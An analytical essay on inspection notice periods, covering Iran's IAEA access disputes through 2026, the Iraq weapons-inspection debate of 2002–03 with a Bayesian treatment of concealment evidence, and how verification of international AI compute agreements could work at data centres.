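Iran and six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) tried to end such waits in the nuclear agreement of July 2015. Iran accepted limits on enrichment in return for relief from sanctions, and it agreed to apply the Additional Protocol again. The 24-hour rule therefore remained the normal one. The agreement added a procedure for the case in which Iran objected to a visit to an undeclared site:

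1. The IAEA tells Iran what concerns it and asks for an explanation. This stage has no time limit.
2. If the explanation does not satisfy it, the IAEA requests access and gives its reasons in writing. Iran may offer another way to resolve the concern, and the two sides have 14 days from the request to agree.
3. If they fail, a Joint Commission of the parties has seven days to decide what Iran must do, by consensus or by the votes of five of its eight members.
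4. Iran has three days to comply.

If the IAEA requested access on 1 June, talks could last until 15 June, the commission could deliberate until 22 June, and Iran would have to admit inspectors by 25 June. The commission's eight members were Iran, the six powers and the European Union, so the United States and the Europeans had the five votes they needed even if Iran, Russia and China objected. After the United States left the agreement in 2018, the four European members needed the support of Russia or China.

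A refusal after the 24 days would have led to a separate dispute process. Unless the parties extended it, that process could take up to 35 days, followed by 30 days in the UN Security Council. Iran could therefore have held out for 89 days before the old sanctions returned. By contrast, the wait at Parchin had lasted more than three and a half years, with no deadline.

### The dispute over the 24 days

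Critics argued that Iran could use the 24 days to hide small-scale work. Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's inspectors, pointed out that people can carry off most of the equipment quickly and use the remaining weeks to lay new floors and repaint. A workshop of a few hundred centrifuges is small enough for this. Iran could also have started cleaning when the IAEA first asked for an explanation, before the 24 days began, or earlier if it knew in advance that the IAEA was interested.

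Defenders replied that uranium is very hard to remove completely. Ernest Moniz, the US energy secretary who had negotiated the technical terms, cited a case in which inspectors found traces after Iran had delayed them for about six months. The case was Kalaye Electric, where Iran had done roughly what Heinonen described. Defenders also expected satellites to watch a suspected site from the day of the request or earlier, so that Iran could not send out trucks or tear up the ground unseen.

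Kalaye supports the defenders' case, but Lavisan-Shian weakens it. Iran learned at Kalaye that rebuilding a room was not enough, and at Lavisan-Shian it removed the buildings and the soil. It might be able to clear a small site this thoroughly within 24 days, though hardly in secret. Satellite images would then provide evidence that Iran had destroyed something, as they did at Parchin, but would not show what it was.

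Each side was therefore right about different violations:

| Violation | What Iran could remove in 24 days | What would probably remain | Stronger argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a reactor | Very little | The structure, and satellite images of it | Defenders |
| Enriching uranium in a small hidden plant | Centrifuges, pipes, floors and wall surfaces | Uranium particles, unless Iran razed the site | Defenders |
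| Storing uranium in sealed containers | All the containers | Particles from leaks, if there were any | Neither clearly |
| Making centrifuge parts, or testing machines without uranium | All the machinery | Little that points to enrichment | Critics |
| Testing explosives with a substitute for uranium | The test chamber and instruments | Perhaps marks on the building | Critics |
| Designing a weapon on computers | Everything | Nothing at the site | Critics |

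For the last row, the 24-hour rule would also be too slow.

The defenders could accept the critics' rows and still argue that no state can build a bomb without fissile material, which Iran would have to produce somewhere that leaves traces. This argument was strong in 2015, when the agreement reduced Iran's stock of enriched uranium to 300 kg at no more than 3.67%. It is much weaker for a state that already holds uranium enriched close to weapons grade. Much of the remaining work, such as testing explosives and making components, is small in scale and can go on for a long time without using the uranium. By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. It contained as much as 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kg that the IAEA counts as enough for one bomb.

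### After the strikes of June 2025

By then the 24-day procedure no longer had any practical force. Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, which ended complementary access. Its basic safeguards agreement still required it to admit inspectors to declared plants. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities from 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the bombing began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA.

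Iran and the IAEA then argued over the practical arrangements for inspections. On 9 September 2025 they signed an agreement in Cairo, which World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation* described as helping to clear the way for inspectors to return. The IAEA would continue to give advance notice of inspections at undamaged plants. For the bombed plants, Iran would first report on their condition and on the uranium there, and the two sides would then discuss how inspectors could check the report. Iran had promised to send the report "at the earliest possible time" but set no date, so it could postpone access to the bombed sites by not sending it.

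Advance notice did not secure access even to undamaged plants. On 10 and 11 September the IAEA announced inspections at four undamaged plants in Tehran and seven inspections at undamaged plants in Isfahan. Iran at first gave access to only one plant, a research reactor in Tehran. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran had received 14 days' notice, twice the longest minimum in the standard rules. In November Iran wrote that all cooperation depended on a decision of its Supreme National Security Council, which in effect turned notice of an inspection into a request for permission.

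Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement after ten weeks, in response to the IAEA board's call on 20 November for it to account for its uranium (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). Some access continued. By late February 2026, inspectors had visited every undamaged plant at least once, except a power station in the early stages of construction. They had not visited any of the bombed plants.

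That month the IAEA told Iran that satellite pictures showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched up to 20% and 60%. The agency asked to check the stock as soon as possible. Iran replied the same day, calling normal inspections untenable, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). Defenders of the 2015 agreement had counted on satellites to watch a site during a delay. The satellites did record the traffic at Isfahan, but without inspectors nobody could tell whether the vehicles belonged to repair crews or were carrying uranium away.

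The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, and the IAEA again stopped its work. In June, after the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said that inspections would go ahead and that he was working on the arrangements, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Iran says American attacks resumed about three weeks after the signing. On 9 September 2026, the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

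### Iran's case for refusing

Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Najafi (2026), argued that day in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* that safe access was "materially impossible" during a war and that treaty law excuses a state from what it cannot perform. He added that the IAEA had itself withdrawn its inspectors for safety reasons. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, Farrey (2026) replied for Britain, France, Germany and the United States that the IAEA saw no technical or nuclear safety reason to stay away and could resume inspections at short notice. The statement also held that no circumstances allow Iran to suspend its obligations.

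Najafi's argument is strong for the weeks of bombing, when no inspectorate would send people in, but weak for the quieter months. Between September 2025 and February 2026, inspectors worked in Tehran and Isfahan without Iran claiming that every visit was too dangerous, and Iran could have sent a written report on the bombed plants without admitting anyone. Iran may have had a reason to withhold that report even if it was not hiding a violation. A report on where the uranium is would help anyone planning to bomb it, and one of the governments demanding the report had already bombed Iran twice.

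In November 2026 the IAEA proposed gradual steps towards the return of its inspectors to Iran (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, answered on 29 November that the agency could not demand inspections under threat of attack while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). This makes access depend on a political statement, a condition that changes to notice periods or inspection procedures could not meet.

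### An enrichment plant without an address

Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. The IAEA asked for immediate access and Iran agreed, but the bombing started on 13 June, the day the visit was due. No inspector has seen the plant since. In its report of November 2026, the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026). Diplomats believe the plant is in the tunnel complex.

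Only Iran knows where inspectors would have to go. If it had installed centrifuges but not yet fed them uranium, it could have moved every machine in the past 17 months and left no uranium particles behind. If it did enrich uranium there, inspectors should still find particles in samples, provided Iran eventually takes them to the right tunnel.

### Why lost continuity differs from a delay

IAEA inspectors measure a country's uranium once, then use seals, cameras and the operator's records to confirm that nothing has changed, so they don't have to weigh all of it at every visit. The agency calls this continuity of knowledge. If access to one suspected site is delayed by 24 days, inspectors lose some evidence about that site, but they keep continuity of knowledge elsewhere, so their figures for the rest of the country still hold.

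The 440.9 kg of uranium in Iran is an estimate for 13 June 2025, of which the IAEA had verified 432.9 kg. The agency has been unable to check the figure since. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (Murphy, 2026) reported on 19 November 2026 that Iran had still not said what happened to the stock, and that Bushehr, an undamaged power station, was the only site inspected in the previous quarter. By then the agency had not checked the uranium for 17 months, although it aims to detect a diversion of such material within one month.

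Residual traces are little help with this problem. Iran declared its 60% uranium, so particles of it at Fordow or in the Isfahan tunnels would be expected and would not show whether the cylinders were still there. Inspectors need to find the cylinders, compare their seals and serial numbers with the old records, and measure the contents. If everything matched, they could restore most of what they knew. But if they found only 90% of the stock, the missing 44 kg could contain about 26 kg of uranium-235, slightly more than one bomb's worth, and might lie under the rubble or in a hidden store. Searching the rubble could take years.

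Inspectors are in a worse position on centrifuges because they have no recent count. Since February 2021 they have not seen the workshops that make and assemble the machines, and the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) states that the agency cannot give any information on the current number. Iran could have put some of them in an undeclared building, and inspectors have had no complementary access since 2021 to look for them.

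## Whether concealment proves a violation: Iraq in 2002 and 2003

After Iran laid asphalt at Parchin and Iraq kept inspectors waiting outside its ministries, many observers concluded that each government was hiding a violation. The United States and Britain drew this conclusion about Iraq in 2002 and used it to argue for war. They invaded in March 2003 and found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

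### From cleaned sites to hidden weapons

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Iraq obstructs inspectors and cleans sites before they come.
2. A state that does this has something to hide.
3. What Iraq is hiding is its banned weapons.
4. Iraq therefore has banned weapons.

The CIA's public paper *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (October 2002) contains a version of this argument. The agency noted that Iraq had often sanitised sites before inspectors arrived and had never accounted for 15,000 artillery rockets of a type it had used for nerve agents, or for about 550 mustard shells. It judged that these gaps and Iraq's current production capacity "strongly suggest" a stockpile, probably of 100 to 500 tonnes. The agency also cited rebuilt chemical plants and suspicious purchases abroad, so its case did not rest on concealment alone.

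The third premise was false. Iraq had obstructed inspectors throughout the 1990s and did have things to hide, but by 2002 these were records, plans and the regime's own secrets. The first premise was also weaker than it seemed, because the evidence that Iraq was still cleaning sites in the winter of 2002–03 was thin.

It is less clear how much the argument influenced the decision to invade. In a British government memo from July 2002, reproduced by the National Security Archive (2013), the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service reported after talks in Washington that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy". If he was right, the argument mainly helped to justify a decision President Bush had already made, though many analysts may still have believed it.

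### What had happened to the weapons

In the spring of 1991, it would have been correct to infer from Iraq's concealment that it was violating its obligations. Iraq declared only some of its missiles and chemical weapons and tried to hide its nuclear and biological programmes altogether. According to the Iraq Survey Group, Saddam Hussein expected sanctions to last no more than three years, and his officials thought they could outlast them by making limited concessions.

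The inspections were more thorough than Iraq had expected. In July 1991 Saddam ordered Hussein Kamel, his son-in-law and weapons chief, to destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons in secret. Iraq did not document the destruction, so it could not later prove that the weapons were gone. Amir al-Sa'adi, a presidential adviser, thought the decision had done Iraq as much harm as invading Kuwait. UN inspectors supervised the destruction of more than 40,000 other chemical munitions, but that did not help Iraq account for the ones it had destroyed itself.

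After the invasion, American officials gradually accepted that this had happened. David Kay, the Iraq Survey Group's first head, told the US Senate in January 2004 that "we were almost all wrong" (quoted in SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors*). A year later the CIA concluded that Iraq "probably did not pursue chemical warfare efforts after 1991", the Los Angeles Times (2005) reported.

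### Why Iraq went on behaving as if it were guilty

The CIA examined its mistake in *Misreading Intentions*, a secret review dated 5 January 2006. The National Security Archive (2012) obtained a copy after almost six years, with many passages still blacked out. In the parts that Time quotes, the reviewers concluded that Iraq's leaders had panicked in 1991, and that they chose to disclose more and cooperate better after Hussein Kamel defected in 1995 because he could reveal what they had hidden. Iraq's statements by the end of that year were "for the most part, accurate", according to a passage in SASS Institute's *A Classified CIA Mea Culpa on Iraq* (2012). The reviewers added that analysts had not spent enough time considering whether Iraq had changed.

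Analysts instead took the new documents as proof of how much Iraq had hidden before, and looked harder for the rest. The defector Hussein Kamel's revelations had convinced them that Iraq was still lying, but he had also confirmed its most important claim. He told the UN that he had ordered the destruction of all the banned stocks, as Musings on Iraq's *Iraq's Rejection Of UN Inspectors Led To Mistrust Over WMD* (2019) recounts. The analysts' renewed suspicion strengthened Iraqi leaders' belief that inspections would never end the sanctions.

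Iraq also had reasons to keep secrets that did not involve existing weapons. The CIA reviewers listed its reputation, security, technological capabilities and status, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Can lessons from Iraq be applied to US-Iran tensions?*

Saddam also wanted to keep the knowledge needed to build weapons. His secretary told the Iraq Survey Group that Saddam had instructed scientists in 1991 to "preserve plans in their minds". Two senior scientists said Hussein Kamel had announced in 1993 that the programmes would resume and expand once inspectors left. Many former officials believed that Saddam intended this, but his science adviser, Ja'far Diya' Ja'far, never heard him say so explicitly. Iraq may therefore have been hiding an intention to rearm, which would have given the Security Council good reason to keep the sanctions.

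After his capture, Saddam gave the FBI another motive, saying he had lied about his weapons to keep Iran guessing. A retrospective on CBS News adds that he expected the CIA to discover that the weapons were gone, after which the United States would lift the sanctions. This account relies heavily on a prisoner's explanation, and he may have preferred citing fear of Iran to admitting a blunder. It is also hard to reconcile with Iraq's official denials that it had any weapons, unless he hoped that Iran would disbelieve them.

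### A tip-off that was partly a maintenance call

UN inspections resumed on 27 November 2002. Within days, the director of the Mother of All Battles company, a military-industrial complex south of Baghdad, said he had received an hour's notice of a supposedly unannounced visit. The Independent's *Security blow as base chief is tipped off* reported that a UN spokesman could not explain the warning. A senior UN official thought the Iraqi minders, who followed the UN cars without knowing the destination, might have guessed it from the direction of travel and alerted the site.

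The spokesman, Hiro Ueki, later gave a simpler explanation, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported. The IAEA had told the company that two technicians would check the old surveillance cameras there. It had also asked a second site, Al Qa'qaa, for help removing an air sampler. Ueki said inspectors sometimes gave this kind of notice for work on monitoring equipment, but not for other inspections.

Iraq had therefore received official notice of the inspections at both sites, although Ueki had earlier told reporters that the UN did not notify Iraq of visits. He did not specify in his statement how far ahead the company had heard, so the director's hour of warning might still have come from the minders. The UN had reason to worry about leaks, because it could not sweep its Baghdad headquarters for microphones and its staff held confidential talks outdoors. But at the Balad military base, the inspectors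 appeared to surprise the soldiers and stopped anyone from entering or leaving.

### Powell and Blix on the same winter

On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, presented the Security Council with intelligence suggesting that Iraq had cleaned sites and removed evidence before inspections. A White House paper from the same period accused the Iraqi office that worked with the inspectors of warning sites before inspections, and accused the Special Security Organization of tracking the teams' numbers, equipment and direction of travel.

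Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, replied nine days later. By then his teams had made more than 400 inspections at more than 300 sites, all without notice and almost always with prompt access. Blix (2003) said in *Briefing of the Security Council* that they had in no case seen "convincing evidence that the Iraqi side knew in advance that the inspectors were coming". UNMOVIC repeated this finding in its report on the period to 28 February, carried by the news site Scoop, after more than 550 inspections at about 350 sites, 44 of them new.

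Powell's claim and Blix's can both be true. Iraq knew from November that inspectors were returning and could expect them at every declared site, so it could have cleaned those sites without learning the date of any visit. Blix's finding also did not rule out leaks, because inspectors would see no sign of a successful one.

Blix disputed one of Powell's examples. American analysts had identified trucks at a munitions depot as chemical decontamination vehicles and concluded that Iraq was moving forbidden munitions before an inspection. Blix said that the two satellite pictures were taken several weeks apart and that the movement could just as easily have been routine. Elsewhere, intelligence tips had led his inspectors to sites that held only conventional munitions, which the Iraqi army was moving around the country for its own reasons. Another tip led them to documents on uranium enrichment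 in a private home, so the household had probably not known that the inspectors were coming.

Powell also cited, as evidence of obstruction, an intercepted conversation in which one Republican Guard commander told another to "remove" mentions of nerve agents. A later Pentagon study concluded that he and the intelligence agencies had misread it, according to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts*. Musings on Iraq describes the order as part of a search for leftovers that Iraq meant to hand over to the inspectors. Even a government that has decided to comply has to search its old stores and throw out forbidden items, and from outside this can look just like a cover-up.

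### How much a cleaned site proves

Bayes' rule shows how much an observer should learn from seeing a state clean a site. The observer starts with the odds that the state has banned weapons and multiplies them by a ratio:

new odds = old odds × P(cleaning | weapons) / P(cleaning | no weapons)

The first probability is how often a state with weapons would clean its sites, and the second is how often a state without them would. Suppose states with weapons clean their sites 90% of the time. The table shows the probability that a state has weapons after the observer sees cleaning, for two starting estimates of that probability.

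| How often states without weapons clean | Starting at 50% | Starting at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 69% |
| 50% | 64% | 31% |
| 75% | 55% | 23% |

Seeing a state clean a site is strong evidence of weapons if innocent states rarely do so, but almost no evidence if they do so three-quarters of the time. Iraq probably belonged near the bottom of the table, since its security services hid private and political papers from inspectors whether or not a site was connected to weapons.

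Analysts may also be wrong that anyone cleaned the site. Suppose that states with weapons clean 90% of the time and innocent states 10%, but analysts mistake ordinary activity for cleaning 30% of the time. They would then report cleaning in 93% of cases with weapons and 37% of cases without. A report should therefore raise a 50% estimate that a state has weapons to about 72%, rather than the 90% it would justify if analysts never made that mistake.

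Analysts in 2002 could point to many suspicious sites, and weak evidence can add up. If innocent states clean such sites 75% of the time and guilty states do so 90% of the time, ten independent cases would raise the estimated probability of a violation from 50% to about 86%. But if one order from Baghdad caused all ten, the other nine would add little to the first, and the estimate should stay near 55%.

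The missing records are weak evidence for the same reason. Iraq had destroyed weapons without documenting it, so its accounts would have had gaps whether or not it had kept others. Blix told the Council that one Iraqi document suggested some 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for, but warned that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist."

Fruitless inspections should also have lowered the estimated probability that Iraq had weapons. Suppose that, if Iraq had weapons, inspectors would have had a 60% chance of finding some by mid-February. Finding none should then have lowered an estimate of 55% to about 33%. An analyst who believed the White House paper's claim that Iraq moved the material constantly could put the chance of a find at only 10%. The estimate should still have fallen, though only to 52%. Inspections could never have lowered the estimate of an analyst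 who counted every empty site as a sign of better concealment.

### If inspectors cannot prove absence

Defenders of a tougher approach reply that no number of visits can prove a country the size of Iraq has no hidden weapons, and that inspectors who treat obstruction as harmless reward it. Blix accepted much of this. He told the Council that Iraq had to provide the evidence rather than leave inspectors to find it. He cited South Africa as a model, which had won the world's confidence by cooperating fully with the IAEA for two years while dismantling its nuclear weapons programme.

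But Iraq could not hand over records it had never made. In February 2003 it gave UNMOVIC the names of 83 people to interview who had taken part in destroying chemical weapons in 1991. It also suggested measuring what remained of the anthrax and nerve-agent ingredients it had poured into the ground, though Blix's experts doubted this would work. These offers came very late, and few Iraqis agreed to be interviewed without an official or a tape recorder present.

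The inspectors did find one clear violation, and it did not involve concealment. Iraq had declared its Al Samoud 2 missile, and experts calculated from Iraqi data that it could fly farther than the permitted 150 kilometres. The United Nations (2003) recorded that by 7 March Iraq had accepted that it must destroy the missiles. Some Council members wanted to give the inspectors more time, while others insisted that Iraq had not decided to comply. The inspectors left on 18 March, the day before the war began. Blix said he did not think it reasonable to end inspections after three and a half months, according to UN News' *Probe for Iraqi weapons should have continued*.

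The Security Council could also have punished obstruction without inferring that Iraq had weapons. Resolution 1441 demanded immediate, unconditional and active cooperation, so a blocked visit was a violation whatever the building contained. If a violator thinks inspectors have a 50% chance of catching it, and expects ten years of sanctions if they do, the penalty for refusing them must be worse than five years of sanctions to deter it. An innocent state can avoid that penalty by admitting inspectors, provided that managed access protects its other secrets.

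## Notice periods for inspections of AI data centres

Inspectors checking compliance with an AI agreement would mainly visit data centres, which house the computers used to train and run AI models. Some of the evidence there, such as electrical transformers and cooling equipment, would take weeks to remove, so it would still be in place even under the slow inspection timetable of the Chemical Weapons Convention. But an operator can stop a computation in seconds and delete a file in minutes, whereas Iraqi officials needed hours to burn a ministry's papers.

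### A violation that lasts two days

Companies train a model by running a huge number of arithmetic operations on thousands of specialised chips. This produces a file of numbers, called the model's weights, which anyone with enough chips can copy and run. Several proposals would limit the number of operations in a training run, because chips are easier to track than data or ideas. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting work towards AI that is much smarter than people at every mental task. The draft agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

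These limits determine how quickly inspectors would have to arrive. An H100 can perform up to about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training achieves half of that, 10²⁴ operations would take a single chip about 23,000 days. Sixteen chips would need four years, and a thousand would need 23 days. Ten thousand would need about 56 hours, so a large data centre could begin and finish a forbidden run within the maximum of 61 hours that New START allowed between the notice of arrival and the inspection. Twenty visits a year to the same building, on random days, would have only about a 12% chance of catching such a run in progress.

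### How long the evidence lasts

Suppose a data centre holds 10,000 H100s in 1,250 servers, and 20 crews each need half an hour to take out one server. Removing all the chips would take about 31 hours. The table compares this time, and rougher estimates for other evidence, with the longest time a host could know which site had been chosen before inspectors entered. It assumes that nothing stops the removal.

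| Evidence | Clean-up time | INF Treaty (10 hours) | New START (25 hours) | Chemical Weapons Convention (39 to 120 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power and cooling equipment | Weeks | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| 10,000 installed chips | About 31 hours | Two-thirds remain | A fifth remain | All could be gone |
| A running computation | Seconds | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A stored model | Minutes | Gone | Gone | Gone |
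| Logs that the operator can edit | Minutes | Unreliable | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| Records that outsiders hold | Beyond the operator's reach | Remain | Remain | Remain |

The INF Treaty and New START would protect the chips better than the table suggests, because their movement freezes began within an hour of the site designation. Crews could remove only 40 servers in that hour, about 3% of the total. But a state with a single forbidden site could start removing servers when it received the notice of arrival, giving it 21 hours before the freeze under the INF Treaty and 37 under New START. Thirty-seven hours is enough to empty the building. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no freeze, and a host can wait 24 hours before it begins to record departing vehicles. By then, crews could have removed 77% of the servers.

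Even if an operator trucked chips away before an inspection, the trucks might show up on satellite images, and the empty racks would need an explanation. A day's delay does little harm to a chip count if cameras or guards already watch the doors. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments could immediately start sending inspectors to each declared data centre to count the chips and install cameras to confirm that none leave.

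Same-day notice would be far too long for checking what the chips are doing. An operator can stop a computation and restart the machines, which clears it from their working memory. Inspectors who arrive ten hours later find idle chips, or chips doing permitted work. A stored model can also be moved quickly. A model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers in the file), at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, which a connection of 100 gigabits per second can send elsewhere in under three minutes. Satellites can't photograph this transfer as they can a missile being moved by road.

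How long a log lasts depends on who holds it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 technical methods, notes that cloud companies already record which chips a customer uses, for how many hours and with how much power. They bill from these records, so an operator who falsified them would also have to deceive its customers or accountants. Electricity meters belong to another party, but power use reveals little about purpose, because a climate simulation can draw as much as a training run. Ansari also found no published false-alarm rate for meters. Software that classifies computations by their power and network use has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but only where nobody was trying to fool it.

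Staff memories may be the closest thing a data centre has to residual traces, because engineers will remember a run even if the operator deletes its logs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six independent layers of verification, three of which rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence services. These three could start with little preparation. Their value depends on how many people took part and how loyal they are, which outsiders can hardly estimate.

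### Freezing the record before the notice

A movement freeze can begin an hour after inspectors designate a site because chips are slow to move, but an hour is too long for software. A software freeze has to take effect before the operator learns of the inspection, so the data centre must already be keeping records that the operator cannot change afterwards.

Scher and Thiergart describe one way to do this. A secure processor would sit beside each AI chip, in a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it, and save snapshots of the chip's memory. Inspectors could later compare a snapshot with the work the operator had declared for that moment. If the snapshots came at random times, the operator could not know when to run only declared work. Boyer and colleagues proposed cameras at enrichment plants for a similar purpose.

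Once the record is safe, a long notice period does little harm, because whatever data the operator produces must still match the snapshot. The operator could have weeks to prepare the data for checking and separate out other customers' secrets, so protecting those secrets would largely stop conflicting with preserving evidence.

Inspectors could instead stay on site permanently, as they did at the Votkinsk missile plant. Scher and colleagues would begin with ongoing physical access to the chips and rely on fewer inspections as tamper-resistant devices became available. Resident inspectors don't need to give notice, but they cannot tell what a chip is computing by looking at it, so they would still need instruments.

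### Fingerprints of everything that leaves

The most detailed design for a continuous record comes from Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. It uses hashes, which are short fingerprints that a computer calculates from data. If someone changes a single character, the fingerprint changes, and nobody can in practice construct different data with the same one. The scheme works in four steps:

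1. A device on every cable between the data centre and the outside world copies the traffic, calculates hashes and sends only those to the inspectors, who note the time.
2. The operator stores the full data for as long as the agreement requires.
3. Inspectors later choose some of the hashes at random.
4. The operator sends the matching data to a secure facility, which confirms that the fingerprints agree and repeats the computation without showing its contents to the inspectors.

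If a fraction p of the records is false and inspectors check k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 random checks have about a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. A data centre with far more traffic needs no more checks if the same share of its records is false.

But one illicit transfer can be a tiny share of the traffic. A single 100-gigabit connection running at full capacity for 30 days carries about 32,400 terabytes, so two terabytes of falsely described data would be one part in 16,200. If all records are the same size, 3,200 checks would have only an 18% chance of finding any of it, and a 95% chance would take about 49,000 checks. The operator would also have to store all 32,400 terabytes until the inspectors had chosen which records to check.

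The IAEA's mailbox system also makes operators commit to their declarations before inspectors choose what to check. But a fuel plant has to hold back the items themselves, so retention periods are short, and an inspection date can leak further ahead than they cover. Data are much easier to keep. If a data centre's operator must store them for a year, learning the audit date a month early does not help it change the hashes it has already sent. Only the choice of which hashes to check has to stay secret, and inspectors can make that choice on the day.

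The mailbox works better when an operator leaves something out, because inspectors can find the undeclared item, whereas an undeclared computation leaves no physical item to find. The device proposed by Cankaya and colleagues therefore has to be on every cable that connects the building to the outside, and someone has to guard the building against hidden connections. Even then, the device would not directly stop a forbidden run inside the building, but it would make it hard to get the results out unnoticed. Cankaya and colleagues are working on further devices for the cables between the chips.

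Re-measurement is also harder. Two weighings of a uranium cylinder should agree closely, but an AI model can give slightly different output each time it runs the same calculation. A cheat might hide information in those differences, so the checking facility has to know how much variation is normal. Cankaya and colleagues leave this problem to others.

Their design does address the operator's fear of spying. Neither side has to trust the other's processor. Glass splitters divide the light in the fibre that carries the hashes, so the operator can read everything the inspectors receive and confirm that it contains only hashes.

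### What exists and what it would need

| Method | What it needs | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Physical access to the building | Possible immediately, according to Scher and Thiergart |
| Billing records and power meters | Cooperation from the cloud or power company | Already in commercial use, according to Ansari |
| Snapshots of chip memory | A secure processor and a tamper-proof case beside each chip | Scher and Thiergart estimated under two years to design and test one version |
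| Fingerprints of outside traffic | Devices on every cable, a guarded building and stored data | A design with a cost estimate, from Cankaya and colleagues |
| Repeating declared computations | A data centre that both sides trust | Still to be built, according to Baker and colleagues |

Existing methods mostly check hardware, whose evidence lasts longest, while methods for checking software are still only designs. Ansari similarly finds that the tools a treaty would need most are the least mature. In Ansari's assessment, surprise inspections are deployable now, but the most demanding level of audit, which includes short-notice inspections, is not.

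Estimates of how long the rest would take differ. In the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. They rely on special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and a jointly verified data centre for sensitive checks. Ansari cites an estimate that security features inside AI chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips, or five and a half to eight years in total.

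The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives an even wider range of estimates for hardware-based checks between governments. Some experts expect production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, and others think it impossible. The experts may disagree more about the opponent than about the engineering. A device that would stop a company from editing its records might not survive a year in a building controlled by an intelligence service.

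Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, which a university or a single government could afford. Building one would test whether the recording works at full speed, but not whether a rival state would accept the facility that has to read the data.

### Suspected sites

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, six of which include challenge inspections. Under *Article X* of a treaty text on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, any party can ask the treaty's inspectorate for a challenge inspection, which a majority of the Executive Council must approve. The accused country then has 24 hours to admit the inspectors. During that time, officials can watch the site and inspect any person or vehicle that leaves.

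This is much stricter than the Chemical Weapons Convention and should work well for chips, since hardly any of the 10,000 in the earlier example could leave unseen with officials at the gates from the first hour. But Article X does not prohibit deleting data during the 24 hours or sending it out by cable. At an undeclared site, no device would have been recording beforehand, so inspectors could count the chips but perhaps not learn what they had computed.

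The vote to approve an inspection could be a bigger problem than the notice period. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to be the first members of an Executive Council. If Article X applied to a council of those two, a majority would require both votes, so either state could block an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids such a veto by keeping the two states in dispute out of the vote. Under Article X, the accused state would also learn of the suspicion before the vote, so its warning time would start before any inspection was approved.

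Article X allows 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. It lets the inspected country approve the inspectors, though the inspectorate would keep lists of people the parties had already accepted. The number of inspections is a political choice. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). The talks failed to produce a complete ban.

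Inspectors also need to know where to go. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets a limit of 16 chips, and a room with 16 chips looks like any other office from above. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, has located facilities that hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. It has traced 15.7 million chips to their owners, but hundreds of thousands to millions still have no known owner.

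Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips would be the first part of an agreement to fail as violations require less computing. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips from the factory, where only a few companies make them, instead of searching for secret buildings. If this worked, inspectors would have to hunt for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

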